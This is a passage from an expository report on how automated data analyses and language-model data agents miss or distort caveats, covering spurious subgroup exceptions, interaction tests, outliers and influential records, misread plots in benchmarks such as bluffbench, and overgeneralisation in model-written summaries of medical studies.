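They also conclude that accuracy and resistance to hints trade off, because the models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to move most. This conclusion is less secure because it rests on 14 models from four companies and measures resistance by the drop in the estimate as a share of the neutral estimate. By that measure, a poor model that goes from 12% to 10% looks steadier than a good one that goes from 2% to 1%, although its estimate fell by two percentage points rather than one.

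A hint can also come from the data's labels. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial regardless of the name or the data. Users can easily check whether a hint affected the answer by repeating the analysis with the opposite hint or with neutral labels.

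### False exceptions

Software that checks every group and reports whatever it finds is less likely to miss a subgroup that departs from the overall trend. But if it checks enough groups, some will look like exceptions just by chance.

If an effect is the same in every group, a test at the 5% level will still report a difference 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false exception is

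1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Tests on the same table are rarely independent. Older people may be more likely to live in certain regions, for instance, and such overlap usually lowers the figure. But 20 tests is few for software that tries every pair of columns.

The best-known demonstration comes from the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2), which tested aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Peto reports that 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 not given it. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a million. To show how subgroup analysis can mislead, the researchers divided the patients by star sign and combined the signs with the least promising results.

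| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |

Aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini. It also appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns.

An apparent exception in a subgroup can do harm if it is plausible but false. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". Only 179 of its 585 patients were women. American regulators approved aspirin for this use in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

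Language models can make the same mistake. Du and colleagues gave some of them real data on Dutch research grants and asked whether it showed a bias in favour of men. Every model got it wrong, either by reading bias into the raw success rates or by explaining them with Simpson's paradox. There was no paradox, because women had not applied disproportionately to the more competitive fields. The gaps within fields favoured men in some and women in others, and were about as large as chance would produce. One field, medical sciences, had a statistically significant gap, but one such result is unsurprising when testing several fields.

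Reporting an exception that arose by chance misleads readers in the same way as omitting a real one. In ISIS-2, aspirin did not reduce deaths among patients born under Libra or Gemini, but a reader who takes this result as advice will be worse off. Chance matters less to a reader who only wants to know what happened to the people in the table. The older participants on the training course did lose money on average, but chance matters when predicting whether the next group of older participants will too.

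### Testing whether two groups differ

A common mistake is to test each group separately, find a significant effect in one but not in the other, and conclude that the groups differ. A smaller group gives a less certain estimate, so it can miss significance even if its effect is the same size. The interaction test compares the two effects directly. *Interaction Testing and Polygenic Risk Scoring*, a study of the genetics of schizophrenia, uses the version proposed by the statisticians Altman and Bland:

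*z* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂) / √(*se*₁² + *se*₂²)

Here, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the estimated effects in the two groups, and *se*₁ and *se*₂ are their standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would typically vary between samples. If the true effects are equal, *z* falls below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5% of the time.

In the kidney-stone data, open surgery was ahead by 6.4 percentage points for small stones, with a standard error of 3.4, and by 4.3 points for large stones, with a standard error of 5.9. So

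*z* = (6.4 − 4.3) / √(3.4² + 5.9²) = 0.3.

There is no sign that the advantage of open surgery depends on stone size. The pooled comparison reversed even though the effect was about the same in both groups, so a search for groups with unusual effects could easily miss it. (The standard errors also show that the famous example is weak evidence about surgery. With the same mix of stones, open surgery leads by 5.4 points with a standard error of 3.4, which could be chance.)

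*Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, a secondary analysis of a trial in healthy older people, found that aspirin did not significantly reduce ischaemic strokes, the kind caused by a blocked vessel, in the trial as a whole. Among people aged 85 or over, however, 14 on aspirin had one, compared with 24 on placebo. The estimated rate was about half as high with aspirin, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.25 to 0.99, so the result was just significant if taken alone. But the test for a difference between age groups gave a *p*-value of 0.15, which means that differences at least that large would turn up about 15% of the time if age did not change aspirin's effect. The researchers discounted the finding for this reason and because the numbers were small.

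The interaction test doesn't correct for searching through many subgroups, though. For the star signs, it gives a significant *z* of about 2.4, using the logarithms of the ratios of deaths and assuming that equal numbers of patients within each sign did and didn't get aspirin. A pair of signs chosen in advance would give a result this extreme by chance about once in 60 tries, but there are 66 possible pairs, and the researchers picked this one because it looked bad.

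A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that each of 20 tests has to reach the 0.25% level. The software will then miss more real exceptions, and it already misses many. If an analyst splits a dataset into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many records. When an interaction test finds nothing in a small group, it is often because the group had too few records to detect a difference.

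Peto offers three partial remedies. Researchers can name one subgroup in advance, with a good reason and a predicted direction. They can use the overall proportional effect as a guide to each group, giving little weight to the group's own result. Or they can look at a more common outcome, such as cancer recurrence instead of cancer death, because more events make subgroup results steadier.

His advice concerns medical trials, and the second remedy probably suits data reports less well. Departments or regions can differ greatly for ordinary reasons, as the hospital departments did in Allen and Peterson's data, so it isn't safe to assume that the average applies to all of them. Naming a few groups in advance is easier to apply to data reports. An organisation could decide before the software runs to always break results down by age, for example, and treat anything else the search finds as provisional.

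A report that mentions a subgroup should give its size, its effect with a range of uncertainty, the result of the interaction test, and the number of groups examined. A short version for the aspirin trial could read, "People aged 85 or over had fewer strokes with aspirin (14 against 24). We compared groups on eight characteristics, and chance could explain this difference (*p* = 0.15)." A possible exception that could cause serious harm may be worth mentioning even when the test is inconclusive, as long as the report includes the uncertainty.

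### Tools that search for subgroups and reversals

*Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) sorts software for finding unusual subgroups into four families. Some programs build up combinations of filters, such as "men", "men over 65" and "men over 65 with kidney failure", and keep the ones that stand out most. Others start from combinations that occur often in the data and rank them. A third family trains a model to predict the outcome and uses it to define groups, and a fourth clusters similar records. Groups defined by filters, like those in an insight miner's records, are much easier to turn into a caveat.

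Sivaraman and colleagues built Divisi, a tool that finds subgroups by combining filters. It searches only approximately so that it can handle tables with many columns. Users can re-rank the groups it finds, edit the filters, and see on a map which groups overlap. Thirteen data scientists tried it while thinking aloud and particularly valued finding variables they hadn't expected to matter. Before building it, the team interviewed three specialists, who had trouble judging whether the differences they saw between subgroups were real. Divisi is meant for exploration, not for testing hypotheses, so a data agent that copied its results straight into a report would be presenting untested leads as findings.

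Other programs look for reversals. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, define one using two groups, *s*₁ and *s*₂, an outcome *Y*, and a column *X* that splits the data further. A reversal occurs if

*P*(*Y* | *s*₁) ≥ *P*(*Y* | *s*₂), but *P*(*Y* | *s*₁, *X* = *v*) ≤ *P*(*Y* | *s*₂, *X* = *v*) for every value *v*,

with no ties in at least one of the two parts. In the kidney-stone data, *s*₁ is the puncture method, *s*₂ is open surgery, *Y* is success and *X* is stone size.

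Such a search tends to find the same reversal more than once. If every customer in the north uses one warehouse and every customer in the south uses another, a reversal by region is also a reversal by warehouse. Yang and colleagues show that a single reversal in a table with seven rows can appear in eight versions. In the real datasets they examined, between 20.3% and 47.8% of reversals were redundant. Their program groups the duplicates, which would keep an automated report from presenting one exception as several.

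The definition doesn't involve causes, so it fits the kidney-stone and blood-pressure tables equally well. In *De-paradox Tree*, Teng and Lin (2026) try to tell users which figure to trust. One of their examples is an American job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, although both Black and non-Black participants earned more than non-participants in the same group. The overall comparison reversed because Black people, who had lower incomes on average, were more likely to join.

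Their program first splits the records into groups in which participants and non-participants have similar characteristics, which deals with confounders such as ethnicity in this example. Within those groups, it then looks for smaller ones with opposite effects, such as older people who gain from the training and younger people who don't. The splits form a tree that users can read from top to bottom.

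Teng and Lin designed the program for people without training in causal analysis, but it assumes that every column users let it split on is suitable. Someone still has to know to include stone size and exclude blood pressure measured after treatment.

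## Outliers and odd records that a summary passes over

Breaking the training-course results down by age would reveal the losses among older participants, but the £9,000 typing error would stay hidden in the average for the under-50s. Finding it requires checking individual records. The report then has to give readers some idea of what the odd entry is, because an error and a genuine extreme value need different caveats, and some odd entries indicate a wider problem.

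### Errors, genuine extremes and clusters

The £9,000 entry is an error, since somebody typed a yearly rise into the weekly column. An identical entry could be a genuine extreme value if one participant had started earning that much more. Odd records can also form a cluster, which shows that part of the data was produced differently. For example, one of the course's centres might have lost its follow-up forms and filled the gaps with the overall average.

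| What the software finds | A sentence for the report |
|---|---|
| A probable error | "One entry of £9,000 looks like a yearly figure. Without it, the average gain is £11 a week." |
| A genuine extreme | "One participant gained £9,000 a week, and the other 999 gained £11 on average." |
| A cluster | "All 40 entries from one centre are exactly £20, so they may be estimates." |

The table often can't show whether an extreme value is wrong. Someone would have to check, for example by asking the participant or looking at a payslip. Software that can't check can still mention the value and give the average with and without it, but it shouldn't delete the value without telling the reader. If one customer accounts for half of a shop's sales, removing that customer as an outlier would hide how much the shop depends on them.

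The 40 entries of £20 equal the average, so they aren't outliers in the usual sense. They are odd only because 40 people's earnings would never all change by the same amount.

### How far one record moves an average

Suppose a table has *n* records, one of them has the value *x*, and the others average *m*. The overall average is

((*n* − 1)*m* + *x*) / *n* = *m* + (*x* − *m*) / *n*,

so the one record shifts the average by (*x* − *m*) / *n*. In the course data, that is (9,000 − 11) / 1,000, or about £9, the difference between the reported £20 and the £11 without the entry.

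A single odd entry shifts the average more in a smaller group. Among the 900 under-50s, the entry raises the average by about £10, from £20 to £30. If it had belonged to one of the 100 older participants, and the other 99 had lost £70 on average, the shift would have been 9,070 / 100, or about £91. The report would then have shown older participants gaining an average of £21 a week. Checking for odd records is therefore more important when results are broken down by subgroup, and the software needs to run the check within each group.

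### Medians, trimmed means and leave-one-out checks

Statisticians have long used summaries that are less sensitive to extreme values. The median is the middle value after sorting, so it is the same whether the largest entry is £9,000 or £173. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the records from each end and averages the rest. A leave-one-out check keeps the ordinary average but also recalculates it without each record in turn, then lists the records whose removal changes it most.

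The median and the trimmed mean can hide a subgroup while protecting against an error. Suppose every older participant lost exactly £70, and every younger one gained about £20, apart from the one with the mistyped entry. The median is £20. Trimming 10% from each end removes the 100 highest entries, including the £9,000, and the 100 lowest, which belong to the 100 older participants, so the trimmed mean is also £20. A report that used either figure would avoid the typing error but still mislead the city planning a course for older people.

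A common quick test for outliers is to compare the mean with the median. A large gap suggests that a few extreme values are pulling the mean. Here both are £20, because the typing error raises the mean by £9 and the older group's losses lower it by £9.

The leave-one-out check works much better on these data. Removing the £9,000 entry changes the mean by £9, while removing any other record changes it by about 9p at most. The check also keeps the mean in the report, so a funder can multiply it by the number of people to get the total gain, which can't be done with the median. But the check tests only one record at a time, and a conclusion can depend on several records together.

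### Finding the few records that a conclusion depends on

Trying every combination of records is hopeless. As Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate, a table of 400 records has more than a billion possible sets of four. If each analysis took one second, testing them all would take over 33 years. Their method finds a good candidate set with much less work:

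1. Give every record a weight of 1, so that dropping a record means lowering its weight to 0.
2. Calculate how fast the result changes as each record's weight starts to fall.
3. Sort the records by this rate, and add up the largest changes in the direction that would reverse the conclusion until the total is big enough.
4. Drop those records and run the analysis again.

In symbols, if ψᵢ is the rate for record *i*, then

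result without the dropped records ≈ original result − (sum of ψᵢ over the dropped records).

For an average, ψᵢ is the record's distance from the average divided by *n*. For the £9,000 entry, that gives (9,000 − 20) / 1,000 = £8.98, and the true change is £8.99. The approximation gets worse as more records are dropped, so the final rerun is essential. If the conclusion reverses on the rerun, it certainly depends on those records. If it doesn't, the method may still have missed a small set that would reverse it.

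Broderick and colleagues found that removing one record out of 16,500 from a study of small loans in Mexico changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits. Other results in economics held even after they removed 5% or 10% of the data.

These influential records need not look odd. Suppose a million people take a course and their weekly earnings rise by £20 on average. The changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of £1,000. The standard error is only £1, so nobody would put the gain down to chance. But dropping the 10,000 people who gained the most lowers the average by about £27, turning the gain into a £7 loss. A bigger table would shrink the standard error, but the result would be just as sensitive to dropping the top 1%, because that depends on how small the effect is compared with the spread of the data. Trimming extreme values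 doesn't reliably fix the problem either, as Broderick and colleagues showed with data from a cash-transfer programme. It's debatable whether readers always need to hear about this, since removing the largest gains lowers any average. The case for telling them is stronger when the conclusion depends on two or three records.

### Two votes out of 57,477

That happened with a well-known ranking of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from match results. If two models have scores θ₁ and θ₂, the chance that the first one wins is

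1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ₁ − θ₂)).

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, adapted the method of Broderick and colleagues to such scores. On several platforms, they looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would swap first and second place. The table gives the results for human votes.

| Platform | Votes to drop | Total votes | Share |
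|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

Both of the Chatbot Arena votes recorded a version of GPT-4 losing to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. In *Study*, a 2026 MIT News article about the work, Broderick suggests that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention, though nobody can know. They may instead have had an unusual but honest preference, in which case the votes are real outliers and belong in the data. MT-bench was much more stable, possibly because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges.

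The Chatbot Arena result is less dramatic than it sounds because the top two models were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Such a small gap is easier to reverse, and a customer choosing between the two models would have lost little either way. The test also selects the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. If two votes went missing at random, the chance of losing exactly these two would be about one in 1.7 billion.

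Data rarely go missing at random, and the people who later rely on a result are rarely a random sample of the people in the table. Broderick and colleagues recommend keeping a fragile result but treating it as less likely to hold for a somewhat different population. For the ranking, the caveat could be, "The top two are too close to separate, because removing two of the 57,477 votes would make them swap places." Software could easily check this before writing the report, since the method took Huang and colleagues less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

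### Odd findings among ordinary ones

A whole finding can be an outlier. *FOX* (Li and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a shop where larger discounts usually go with higher sales, but go with lower sales for technology products sent by second-class delivery. An insight miner that keeps only its highest-scoring findings may never show this exception. FOX instead keeps every finding that meets its basic criteria, including a minimum group size, and scores each one by how far it departs from only those findings that use the same measure and breakdown.

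Li and Wang evaluated FOX with two worked examples and interviews with 12 participants. These methods can show whether people find the tool useful, but not how many exceptions it misses.

### The gorilla in the data

All of these checks depend on somebody choosing a number to calculate, but a plot can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, as long as somebody draws the plot and looks at it.

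Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, gave students invented data on the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differed in their average steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. This group also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla.

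Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 5 (26%) found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 (64%) without. Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as "almost *five* times more likely" to find it, but their figure of 4.8 is an odds ratio. The percentage who found it was about 2.4 times as high.

The *p*-value was 0.034, and the sample was small. The statisticians Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the counts in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found the data about six times as likely if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla as they would be if hypotheses made no difference. The ratio fell to about three when they allowed for an effect in either direction. They think the claim is plausible but call the evidence modest.

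In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) agree that a bad hypothesis is a liability but reject the general conclusion about hypotheses that Yanai and Lercher draw from the experiment. The students could also answer all three set questions without drawing a plot, and many never drew one. So the experiment can't separate the effect of having a hypothesis from the effect of having a task that doesn't require a plot.

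The second explanation alone is worrying for automated reports, because a data agent that works through a list of questions is in much the same position as the first group of students. Those students were also asked an open question at the end, and most still missed the gorilla, so adding "is there anything else?" to an agent's instructions may not be enough.

In *Your AI can't see gorillas* (February 2025), the blogger chi-raag informally repeated the exercise with ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only the open question. Both chatbots plotted the data and then wrote mainly about averages and correlations. Claude described both columns as roughly normal (bell-shaped), an assumption already in the instructions.

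Both chatbots did better when the user uploaded the plot as an image. ChatGPT's answer mentioned an "artistic pattern", and Claude's pointed out curves, bands and gaps that suggested artificial data. Neither identified a gorilla. Claude's answer did include the important caveat to be very cautious about any conclusion from these data, but only after the user had asked it to look at the plot a second time.

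The trial is mainly of historical interest, because it involved one conversation with each of two models that have since had several successors. The posted code loads the women's file as male and the men's file as female, an error the chatbots could not have detected from the two columns of numbers, so their comparisons of the sexes were probably the wrong way round.

### Plots that contradict expectation

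Posit, a company that makes software for data analysis, has tested newer models more systematically. It also builds data agents, and noticed that the language models behind them often described the plot one would expect instead of the one they had drawn. In *bluffbench*, which Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, describe, the model draws a plot and then has to interpret it. The test has two main parts:

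- In 11 cases, the researchers secretly altered a well-known dataset. In one about cars, they reversed the horsepower column, so that more powerful cars appeared to use less fuel.
- In 13 cases, they invented data with names that suggest an obvious relationship. In one, exam scores barely depended on study time, except that students who studied for 20 to 25 hours a week did far better than everybody else.

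The researchers gave each case to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. The models scored only about 10% on the altered datasets, and all three described the reversed car plot as showing the usual relationship. They scored between 50% and 65% on the invented datasets. With neutral column names they scored between 67% and 85%, so most of the difficulty with the altered datasets came from associations the models had already learned.

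The invented exam data, which are closer to a real report, include a cluster of students who studied for 20 to 25 hours. A report should mention that a special programme or a recording error might explain the cluster. All three models' sample answers mentioned the cluster, but Claude's still concluded that more study went with slightly better scores on average.

Couch and Altman tried several remedies, including letting the model write private notes and having a second model describe the plot in words first. They also started the model's answer with the correct interpretation, but the model then contradicted it. None of these remedies helped much on the altered datasets, but the best score on them rose with newer models, from 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to 33% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 67% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting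 much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that Claude Fable 5 reached 73% in June. That may understate its ability, because in most of the cases it failed, a safety filter for biology had passed the request to an older model.

There are also reasons to discount the improvement. Newer models may have learned about the test from published descriptions of it. Posit (2026) calls the setup contrived, because the model has a single tool and interprets the plot immediately after drawing it. A real data agent has much longer instructions and may draw the plot hundreds of turns into a conversation.

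### Subtle artefacts in realistic data

*Bluffbench2*, which Posit released in July 2026, is closer to ordinary work. The agent can run code in R, a programming language for statistics. It first makes a few unrelated plots and tables, and the user's messages include the automatic reminders that real software adds. Then the user asks for a plot that contains a subtle artefact, a pattern produced by data collection or processing. The causes include stuck sensors, swapped columns, mixed units and badly merged tables.

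In one example, a scatter plot of patient data looks mostly normal, but a few points lie exactly on a line. They all come from one study site, where somebody had imputed missing cholesterol values (filled them in with estimates).

The agent gets a full point if its response to the plot request mentions the artefact. It gets half a point if it mentions the artefact only after a further question such as "what do you see in the plot?", and nothing if it never does. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%.

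The models earned half a point for each artefact they detected only after the second question, so the 16% score isn't the share of artefacts they detected. If every success had needed the second question, they would have detected 32%, but none without help. Automated reports are usually written without a second question, so the relevant figure for a reader is at most 16%.

Posit warns against concluding that the models can't read plots. The artefacts are very subtle, and models usually mentioned them when the researchers made them even slightly more obvious. For example, an earlier version of the cholesterol plot had a slightly denser group of points, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently got it right. Posit therefore suspects that the models mostly fail to see the subtle versions, rather than seeing them and not mentioning them. It also believes, without having measured it, that an attentive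 analyst would do very well on the test.

The models sometimes added a fitted line to the plot without being asked, and they seemed much less likely to mention the artefact when they did. The line can cover the points or distract from them, and imputed values may lie right beside it. But the models chose when to add a line, so the difference could partly reflect which plots they added one to. Either way, drawing the raw data first takes almost no effort and is good practice.

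Posit has an interest in these results. It designs its own assistant to stop often and let the user check its work, and it presents the low scores as a reason for caution about more independent agents. The scores may also become outdated quickly, since the best result on the altered datasets in the first test rose from 12% to 73% in nine months.

Data agents can also run numerical checks, but the usual ones would probably miss the imputed cholesterol values. In an ordinary regression, a point's influence on the slope depends on its distance from the fitted line, and a point exactly on the line has no influence. Leaving out the patients with imputed values would barely change the slope, so neither a leave-one-out check nor the method of Broderick and colleagues would flag them. The imputed points still make the relationship look more certain than it is, because they add records without scatter.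 Comparing the scatter around the line at each study site would expose them, since one site would have almost none.

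## Qualifiers lost when text is summarised

When a manager asks a chatbot for a one-paragraph version of a report, the summary can omit the age split and the £9,000 entry even if the report describes both. Much of the best evidence about omissions concerns summarising, but nearly all of it comes from medical research and clinical notes, not data reports.

### Four ways to widen a claim

A summary widens a claim if its version covers more people, times or situations than the original. Here is an invented example of each of the four main ways this happens.

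| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity removed | "Earnings rose for 540 of the 900 younger participants." | "Earnings rose for the younger participants." |
| Past tense turned to present | "The course raised earnings among under-50s." | "The course raises earnings among under-50s." |
| Finding turned into advice | "Under-50s earned more after the course." | "Under-50s should take the course." |
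| Population dropped | "Earnings rose by £30 a week among under-50s." | "Earnings rose by £30 a week." |

The first summary does not show that the 360 younger participants gained nothing. The second implies that next year's course will work too, and the third implies that the gain is worth the time and the fee. The fourth is false for the course as a whole, where the average rise was £20. Dropping a few words can make a true statement false, or leave it true but misleading.

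### Ten models and 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how often language models make the first three changes. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and the rest came from psychology journals and general science journals such as *Nature*.

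Two researchers read every text and coded its conclusions as generalised if any statement of the results was a generic, was in the present tense, or recommended an action. Otherwise, they coded the conclusions as restricted. A third researcher, who didn't know where the summaries came from, coded 100 of the texts and mostly agreed with the first two.

Each request took one of three forms. The simple prompt asked for a summary, the systematic prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows the number of generalised conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts, for the six models that received all three prompts. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves contained such a conclusion.

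| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the study's best-known result, an overgeneralisation rate of 26% to 73% for the last three models. DeepSeek had the lowest rate, with the simple request, and LLaMA had the highest, with the accuracy request.

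Subtracting the number of narrowed conclusions from the number of widened ones lets opposite errors cancel out. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o widened the conclusions of 48 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, for a net score of 45. An older model, Claude 2, widened the conclusions of 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13, so its net score was close to zero even though it had changed the scope of some conclusions.

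Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, it roughly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The study tested only one, very general wording of this request. It didn't test asking the model to keep the past tense and name the group studied, which is closer to what a careful manager would want.

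The coding also has no category for a summary that omits the population a claim applies to. One abstract said that among adults with obesity, bariatric (weight-loss) surgery "was associated" with less cancer. DeepSeek's summary kept the adults with obesity but wrote "is associated", which counts as a widened claim in the study. By the same rules, a summary that kept "was" but left out the adults with obesity would count as restricted. A summary of the course report could similarly drop "among under-50s" and still count as restricted, as long as it stayed in the past tense.

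Other examples are harder to excuse. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two particular weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". It omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, any of which a doctor might well want to know.

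### The comparison with human summaries

To test whether chatbots widen claims more than people do, Peters and Chin-Yee also used 100 medical articles that doctors had summarised for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The human summaries contained generalised conclusions slightly more often than the articles did, but the difference was not significant. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

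The odds are the number of summaries with a generalised conclusion divided by the number without one, so, as in the gorilla experiment, an odds ratio of 4.85 doesn't mean that the percentage was nearly five times as high. If 30% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one, a little more than double.

The comparison used only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out Claude, which did best on the abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for specialists, and a university press office might have widened the claims much more than they did.

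Two articles about the study show people widening its claims. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applies the fivefold figure to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek across 4,900 summaries, but the human comparison behind that figure covered 600 summaries and no version of Llama. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study measured whether conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were wrong.

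### Are newer models worse?

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to overgeneralise more. The net increases with the simple request and the medical abstracts were as follows:

| Family | Older version | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | LLaMA 2: 31 | LLaMA 3.3: 69 |
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 14; GPT-4 Turbo: 30 | ChatGPT-4o: 45; ChatGPT-4.5: 21 |
| Claude | Claude 2: −1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 11; Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 20 |
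| DeepSeek | None tested | DeepSeek: 26 |

The average rises from 18.5 for the four older models to 32 for the six newer ones, but the newer average is about 25 without LLaMA 3.3. ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both did better than GPT-4 Turbo. The trend is real in these data, but it is based on few models, and the accuracy request makes it look stronger.

The results also depend on which abstracts are included. Of the 100 abstracts from outside medicine, 88 already had generalised conclusions, so the models had only 12 left to widen. GPT-4 Turbo's net increase was 30 among the medical abstracts and 3 among the others, so its average over all 200 was 16.5%, which is far from the figure for either group. The newer models summarised only the medical abstracts, so comparing their results with the older models' averages for all 200 would greatly exaggerate the decline.

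All ten models are now well out of date, and searches up to October 2026 found no replication on models released in 2026, so the 26–73% range can't be treated as a current error rate. Grawitch, who criticised the study, ran the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of widening did not reliably appear. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and one article can't show much either way.

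Newer studies measure related problems. *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six criteria. On average, the summaries scored worst for adding claims that had no source in the trial record. That score covers only added claims, so it doesn't show how often the same models dropped a scope condition. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether an operation improved arm function in people with muscular dystrophy, it stated that there were no randomised trials, but left that caveat out of its final answer, which was "yes" instead of "no evidence".

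Summaries can also lose hedges. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening the transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges. In one set-up, formal hedges became more common, but not enough to offset the loss.

Hedges may be disappearing from the original texts as well. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models became widely used, and found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with researchers using models to write, though other changes in the field could also explain it. If an abstract has already lost a hedge, a summary that matches it can still be overconfident, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

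### When widening is what the reader wants

Someone who asks what a study found usually wants to know what it means for them now. "Statins reduce heart attacks" answers that question more fully than "Statins reduced heart attacks in the trial." Grawitch argues that a summary serves a different purpose from an abstract, and that some of the differences counted as errors in the study only reflect this. Grawitch also thinks the comparison with *Journal Watch* doesn't resolve the question, because *Journal Watch*, like an abstract, is deliberately cautious.

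Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They agree that generalising is essential to science, that generics can make findings easier to understand, and that the public reasonably wants to know what results mean for people outside the sample. But they hold that when a user asks only for a summary, its claims should be no broader than the original's. If the researchers chose not to generalise or make recommendations, perhaps because their evidence was too limited, the model shouldn't add either.

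Both positions are reasonable, but for different requests. If a patient asks what a trial means for them, a good answer may have to go beyond the trial, and the writer can say so. If an official asks for a shorter version of a report, they haven't asked for a new inference. The materiality test helps here too. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" probably affects few decisions, but leaving out that dulaglutide had no effect on weight could easily affect one. A count that treats both changes equally can't show how much harm the summaries would do.

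Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, want AI tools for searching scientific literature to report not only how much a summary removes but also whether the reader can recover it. For the course, that could mean a link from the £20 figure to the page with the age split, though this would help only readers who follow the link.

### Proposed causes

Shortening a text makes it more likely to lose its qualifiers, but this can't easily explain the whole effect. The doctors who wrote for *Journal Watch* also shortened articles, without significantly widening the conclusions.

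Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may overgeneralise because they learn from scientific writing, in which scientists often generalise beyond their samples. There is good evidence that scientists do this, but weaker evidence that it causes models to do the same, since models that presumably learned from much the same writing behaved very differently.

Another possible explanation is the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more of the answers they prefer. If raters like confident answers that apply to everybody, models will learn to give them. Peters and Chin-Yee cite some indirect support from studies in which such training made models overconfident or less inclined to hedge. They also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a preview, widened fewer claims than most of the other new models, as they would expect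 from a model still in development. However, this is only one model, and its preview status doesn't show how much of this training it had received.

A third possibility is "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training damages an older skill. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest it as a reason newer models might do worse, but they have no direct evidence that it happened here.

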